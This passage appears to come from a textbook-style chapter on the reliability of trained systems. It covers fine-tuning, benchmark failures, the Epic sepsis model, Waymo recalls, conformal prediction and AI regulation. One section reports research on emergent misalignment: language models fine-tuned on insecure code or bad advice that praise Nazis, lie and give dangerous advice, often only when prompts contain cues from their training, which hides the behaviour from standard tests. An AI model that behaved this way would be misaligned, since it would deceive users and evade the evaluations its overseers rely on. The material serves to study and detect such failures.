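| Full fine-tuning | 2.89 | 4 | 2.08 | 6 | 8.3 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Full fine-tuning raises the new weight and the coffee weight together until their product is 6. No training order includes a cake, so the cake weight stays the same and no longer fits the other two. A held-out test on coffee orders would not reveal the problem.

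The last row is the remedy that Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues recommend. The first stage finds a good last layer, so the second has little reason to disturb the features. In this example it changes nothing, because the feature was already perfect. Real features are not perfect, and the second stage lets the model adapt them to the new task. The researchers tested all three methods on image classification, with six training sets and ten shifted tests:

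| Method | Average accuracy on familiar data | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted tests, all except two designed to reproduce the original conditions. Full fine-tuning still scored about six points below linear probing when the researchers used the shifted data to choose the best time to stop training. The result depends on good starting features. With an older, weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning could do better under shift.

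### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning a language model can also change behaviour unrelated to the new task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

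The training set had only 6,000 examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. In the team's controls, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The insecure code alone therefore could not explain the result.

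Later studies found the effect with other data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, caused it, while correct advice in the same areas did not. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside those subjects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, went from giving over 95% aligned answers to giving more than 40% misaligned ones. The studies used different questions and graders, so these percentages don't show which training data are worst.

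Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used one procedure for eight open models and 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. If a behaviour's rate is r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, the shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Both extremes need some caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of it untouched.

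### Why does a narrow lesson spread?

The best-known explanation is that the model learns to imitate a bad character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that language models learn many characters from their original training text, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more active lowers the loss on every example of bad advice, but that character also behaves badly in other conversations. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

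Other experiments support this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features in previously aligned models, which raised misalignment to as much as 62%. Nadaf removed a small set of persona-related directions from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. However, Nadaf tested only one model, and the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. In Nadaf's comparison, insecure code also produced no more misaligned answers than educational code, so the original control did not replicate.

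Giordani's subtitle instead describes the effect as narrow fine-tuning eroding safety alignment. Such erosion cannot fully explain the effect, because Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had received no safety training.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account and attribute emergent misalignment to ordinary generalisation from the training data. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. When they told a model to play an evil character instead, distance made no difference. The format of the data also mattered, since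 rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the misalignment on average.

The two accounts may be less opposed than they look, because Li and colleagues also found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice changed internally in similar ways. They found little of this similarity between those models and one trained on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, partly because the explanations rest on different models and data.

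### Could developers see it coming?

Li and colleagues' correlation suggests that developers could predict, before fine-tuning, roughly where misalignment will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used activity recorded before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores on individual questions. But both teams already knew that the fine-tuning data would cause misalignment. Li and colleagues averaged their scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so their result is less informative about any single answer.

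Ordinary tests can miss the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt told the model to put its answer in a code template like those in the training data, the rate was 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. They also found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on the educational code, once the test prompts contained cues from that training, so the original control was less harmless than it had seemed.

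Further training can also appear to cure misalignment while leaving failures that standard tests miss. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues tried to remove misalignment with up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Their models passed the standard tests but could still be misaligned when a prompt contained cues related to code.

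Internal measurements may give an earlier warning. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code did misbehave when the prompt resembled the training data. The feature's activity may therefore have reflected a real problem that the test missed, but nobody has confirmed this on the same models.

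### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

General models can also fail unexpectedly without any harmful fine-tuning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four questions that require the same skill but differ in their details. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter score, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries at each. The same five models averaged 86% on this score, from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

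Scores inevitably fall somewhat when a model needs 16 correct answers in a row. If every try had the same independent chance of success, about 96.9%, a model would pass only 60% of families (0.969¹⁶). If it instead always failed the same 17 questions, each in a different family, and no others, its single-try accuracy would be the same, but it would pass 119 of the 136 families, or 87.5%. The real result is much closer to 87.5%, so many of the best models' errors come from particular questions that they get wrong nearly every time.

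Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, even though the errors repeated reliably. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but the other three questions caused little trouble. People's sense of difficulty was no guide either. Across 19 kinds of question, the kinds that people found harder tended to be easier for the models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. Bhatia could explain his puzzle network's failures on easy boards because he knew exactly how he had drawn its training boards. Doing the same for a model trained on a large part of the web would be much harder.

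The test includes only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often these models fail in ordinary use. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. People were right 90.8% of the time on a single try, but they answered only one question from each family and none of the variants.

More reasoning reduces some kinds of failure. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its strict score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, so a hospital or car maker should not assume that a model that is good at mathematics is also good at reading images.

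### The case for narrow tools

Some people conclude that narrow systems are safer. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that nobody should build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence until developers can guarantee that the systems are secure. He recommends "Tool AI" instead, and thinks it could provide much of the benefit. He writes that for nearly any well-defined task, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to do it better than a person.

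The engineering argument for such tools is that people can limit their inputs and outputs. These limits let researchers prove facts about ACAS Xu, the aircraft system. A chest X-ray model that returns one probability may be wrong about a patient, but it can't send an email or recommend a crime. Emergent misalignment requires a model that can answer questions outside its task. Bostrom and Yudkowsky likewise hold that safety problems are easier to foresee when a system works in a single domain.

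But a limited output can still do a lot of harm. The health algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues produced only a risk score, and it directed care away from sicker Black patients on a large scale. A fixed input format also doesn't limit what the input contains. A pedestrian detector always receives the same number of pixels, but they may show almost anything on the road. And constructing the score, which Aguirre expects developers to do, is often the hardest part, as the boat race showed.

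Narrow training also reduces reliability in some cases. If hospitals used only specialist models, they would lose the general models' advantage on unfamiliar scans, and they might have no good tool for tasks with too few labelled examples.

Part of this disagreement disappears if breadth of training and breadth of action can be chosen separately. A hospital could take a network trained on varied images and add a last layer that returns only the probability of one disease. The two-stage method of Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues might preserve much of the network's robustness, while the output would be as limited as a specialist's. This design is compatible with much of Aguirre's argument, because he objects to generality combined with high autonomy and intelligence, and an image model that returns one number has little of either. *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?*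 suggests another combination, in which a specialist handles routine scans and a general model gives a second reading of difficult ones. The hospital would still have to find out which scans its system gets wrong.

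## How are narrow systems used safely when their failures cannot be listed in advance?

People who deploy a trained system usually know that it will fail on some inputs but not which ones. They can restrict where it runs, or arrange for a person or a simpler program to take over when it is likely to be wrong. They also need to measure how well it works where they use it. Many hospitals did not do this with a widely sold model for predicting sepsis.

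### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from data in the record. The model was a logistic regression, like the spam filter with fitted weights. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

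Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, on a measure where guessing would score 0.5. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, summarised in HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUC in that test was 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

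Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which the researcher considered imprecise. Billing codes are a proxy target, like the costs in the health algorithm. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one. The Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

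Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

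Epic released a second version in 2022, built from many small decision trees. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals train it on their own records, with a clinical definition of sepsis as the target. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in live use through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For each system, they chose the alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

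| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the AUCs were close to or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics or tests for infection.

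Most alerts were still false. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce that number, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate. The study didn't measure whether the model saved lives. All four systems had fine-tuned the model on their own patients, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform at a hospital that skips this step.

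In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Epic said it advises customers to test and customise such models locally, according to a statement reported by the journalist Anuja Vaidya.

### Limiting where the system runs

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a driverless taxi, it might specify certain streets, a top speed and dry weather. The operator keeps the taxi out of all other conditions. This approach assumes that people know which conditions are dangerous and can tell when they occur.

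Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has used this method several times. Its cars combine software that people wrote with several trained parts, which do jobs such as detecting objects and predicting what other drivers will do, so they are not strictly narrow systems. But each trained part can fail in the ways that single-task systems do, and combining the parts can cause other failures.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, publishes the recall reports that companies file. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going. That same day, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. It was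 still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

Construction zones on freeways were harder to exclude. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo's review of six cases from April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. A map can exclude planned roadworks, but the car has to recognise the cones if a crew has just closed a lane.

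### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can also flag inputs that look unlike the training data. The simplest method uses the model's confidence, but confidence can be high on an unfamiliar input, as it was when Bhatia's puzzle network was given easy boards. Other methods measure how far an input is from the training examples.

The two thermometers show why such a distance must account for how inputs vary together. Suppose that, in training, each reading varied by several degrees from day to day, but the two usually differed by only about half a degree. Readings of 20 and 30 would each be ordinary, but a gap of 10 degrees is 20 times the usual difference. Checking the gap would catch a problem that separate checks on each thermometer would miss.

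The method assumes that the inputs the model gets wrong are also far from the training data by the chosen measure. This assumption can fail badly with images. In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues trained networks to estimate how probable an image was under the training distribution. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so a check that rejects low-probability images would have accepted the house numbers.

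Even a good detector produces many false warnings when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar scans and 5% of familiar ones, and one scan in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 scans, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so only about one warning in 54 is correct.

A system can also fail on inputs that look familiar. A pneumothorax model that relies on chest tubes would miss an untreated patient even if thousands of training images looked much like that patient's X-ray.

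### Letting the model decline to answer

A model that may abstain answers when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the case to a person. The right threshold depends on the costs. If a mistake costs 1 and a person's review costs c, the model should answer only when

1 − p < c

where p is its probability for its best answer. For example, if a radiologist's time costs a tenth as much as a wrong diagnosis, the model should answer only when p is above 90%.

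The rule works if the probabilities are right, or at least if the model's less confident answers are wrong more often. Neither condition held at the new hospital for the X-ray model that followed a scanner mark. The model was 83% confident whenever the mark and the shadow disagreed, so with a threshold of 80% it would have answered all of those cases and got most of them wrong.

Abstaining also leaves some cases without the model's help, and accuracy figures often exclude those cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second sepsis model's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches about 54% of all cases at Emory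 and 42% at Michigan. Doctors may recognise many of the excluded cases unaided, since these patients are already ill when they arrive.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It needs n labelled examples that nobody used in training, called the calibration set. In a common version, each example gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means that the model did badly. If α is the acceptable error rate, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

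k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new case, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a hospital has nine calibration scans with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85, and accepts an error rate of 20%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.40 to enter the set:

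| New scan | Healthy | Pneumonia | Tumour | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Healthy |
| B | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.44 | Pneumonia or tumour |
| C | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | Empty |

The hospital could send scans B and C to a radiologist, since the model has not settled on one label for either.

If the new scan comes from the same source as the nine calibration scans, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. In eight of those places the score is no higher than q, so the set contains the correct label at least 80% of the time. This argument requires only that the ten scans be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, although a bad model will produce large sets that are of little use.

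The 80% is an average over the possible draws of calibration scans and over patients. With only nine calibration scans, the true rate for a particular hospital could easily be ten points higher or lower. Some groups of patients may also do much worse than others.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new cases no longer come from the same source as the calibration data. Suppose a different hospital calibrates its model for 90% coverage, and the prediction sets contain the right label for 95% of scans from fixed machines and 70% of scans from portable ones. If 20% of the calibration scans are portable, average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If the model is then used in a ward where 60% of scans are portable, coverage falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. The threshold stays the same, and the method has no built-in check to detect the drop.

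In 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new cases. In their experiment, coverage from ordinary conformal prediction fell clearly short of the 90% target after a shift, and weighting restored it to about 90%. But calculating the weights requires knowing how much more common each kind of input has become, and the method doesn't handle changes in which label is correct for a given input.

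In the sepsis study, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. The two hospitals had fine-tuned their models separately, which could explain part of the difference, but a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed a very different share of cases.

### Monitoring for drift

Conditions at one hospital can also change slowly, which engineers call drift. Monitoring compares recent inputs, outputs or results with those from a period when the system worked well. For example, if a model normally flags 5% of 2,000 patients a week, the weekly count should be about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. A week with 140 alerts would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

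The hospital would then have to find out why. A flu outbreak and a faulty laboratory machine could both produce 140 alerts, but only the faulty machine would make the model less accurate. Drift can also make the model worse without changing the number of alerts, so the hospital needs to check some predictions against what happened to the patients.

This check assumes that the model does not affect the outcomes, but a model in use can. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A sepsis alert could prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient's record would then seem to confirm the alert. The researchers found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the four health systems switched to the second version. This is reassuring about the switch, but all four had already been using the first version's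 alerts, so the comparison could not reveal an effect that both versions share.

### Written rules around a trained part

Engineers can put a hand-written program between a trained part and the world, so that the program overrides outputs that people know to be dangerous. For example, a car needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

to stop, where v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration. At 15 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that is 7.5 + 18.75 ≈ 26 metres. A written rule could make the car brake whenever a distance sensor reports an object closer than this in its path, even if the trained detector has not recognised the object.

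Engineers can test such a rule much more thoroughly than a large network, and can sometimes use formal verification to prove facts about it. But the rule depends on the sensor. It will also make the car brake for a drifting plastic bag unless something can tell a bag from a child, which is the task people could not write rules for.

A rule also covers only the failures its writers thought of. For example, the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early did not protect it against the trick with the ring.

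### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that approached such a bus from a side street on 22 September 2025. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and continued down the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

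NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed. This is an example of what Sculley and colleagues call "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

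Waymo deployed the new release widely in mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

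The violations continued. Austin's school district documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company by email whether it had done so. The district's request would have narrowed the operational design domain without anyone having to find the cause of the violations first, but Waymo would have had to suspend its taxi service during those hours.

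In a later incident with a different cause, a car stopped correctly and passed the decision to a person, as an abstaining system should, but the person got it wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

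This case also shows that even an exact written rule depends on correct information. A program can apply "Stay stopped while the lights are flashing" only if something correctly identifies the vehicle as a school bus and detects that its lights are flashing. In a driverless car, trained parts or a remote assistant provide that information.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is a good sign, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and police don't see every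 violation. To apply the rule of three, we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars had met.

### The violations beside the crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison between its crash rates and those of human drivers in the same cities. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The last row below is an estimate from the 12 citations and NHTSA's figure of two million miles a week:

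| Events per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Crashes in which any airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| School-bus citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | about 0.8 | No comparable figure |

Waymo calculated the crash rates itself and had to make several adjustments. It reports almost every crash its cars have, while people fail to report about a third of crashes with injuries, so Waymo raised the human injury rate. It also adjusted for where in each city its cars drive most.

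An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than people did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all reportable crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4% higher than people's, but the sample there was small.

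The good crash record is compatible with the repeated violations because stopped school buses make up a tiny part of all driving, so the average is a poor measure of how the cars behave near them. The citation rate also doesn't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people at this task. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But the August software put the same fault into about 3,000 cars, while a person's misjudgment affects only the car they are driving. Because the cars share software, Waymo was also able to update all of them in less than two weeks.

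Children near schools are also among the people a low average crash rate helps least if the system still has a particular failure that endangers them. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance. NHTSA is investigating a crash on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

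### Rules without a full specification

Regulators can't require a complete specification, because nobody can write one. In recent rules, they instead ask developers to state the conditions of use, justify their data, measure errors and monitor the system after release.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews significant changes to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. This is awkward for a model that hospitals need to retrain. A 2022 change in the law lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

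For example, a plan might allow retraining on a hospital's own scans as long as the new model performs at least as well as the old one on a fixed test set. This protects only against failures that the tests can detect. A similar plan for Waymo's August release would have caught the fault only if its tests had included encounters with stopped school buses.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars. It supplements ISO 26262, which Salay and Czarnecki criticised for assuming complete requirements, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but does not perform well enough. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a manufacturer sets safety requirements for the trained part and its data, gathers evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps checking this during use. A PAS is a publicly available specification,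 which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a concept paper, whose second edition appeared in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, but leaves more independent systems for later. Applicants define an operational design domain, show that their data cover it adequately, and document the training and testing of the model. EASA calls this learning assurance. It replaces the usual step of tracing each line of code to a requirement, because a model's weights cannot be traced that way. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal rules based on this work.

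The EU AI Act applies more broadly, and its high-risk category includes many medical devices and systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. It leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use and, where relevant, protect the system against adversarial inputs and tampering with its training data. The Act also requires monitoring after sale. Like the FDA, it lets developers plan certain changes in advance and make them later without a new assessment.

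As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems in its list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

Article 15 does not set a minimum accuracy, because a figure suitable for a sepsis model would not suit a credit-scoring model. Technical standards can specify how to measure accuracy, but the accuracy figure in the instructions still comes from the developer's own tests. Epic's first sepsis model had such a figure, and hospitals had to test the model themselves to find out that it did not apply to their patients.
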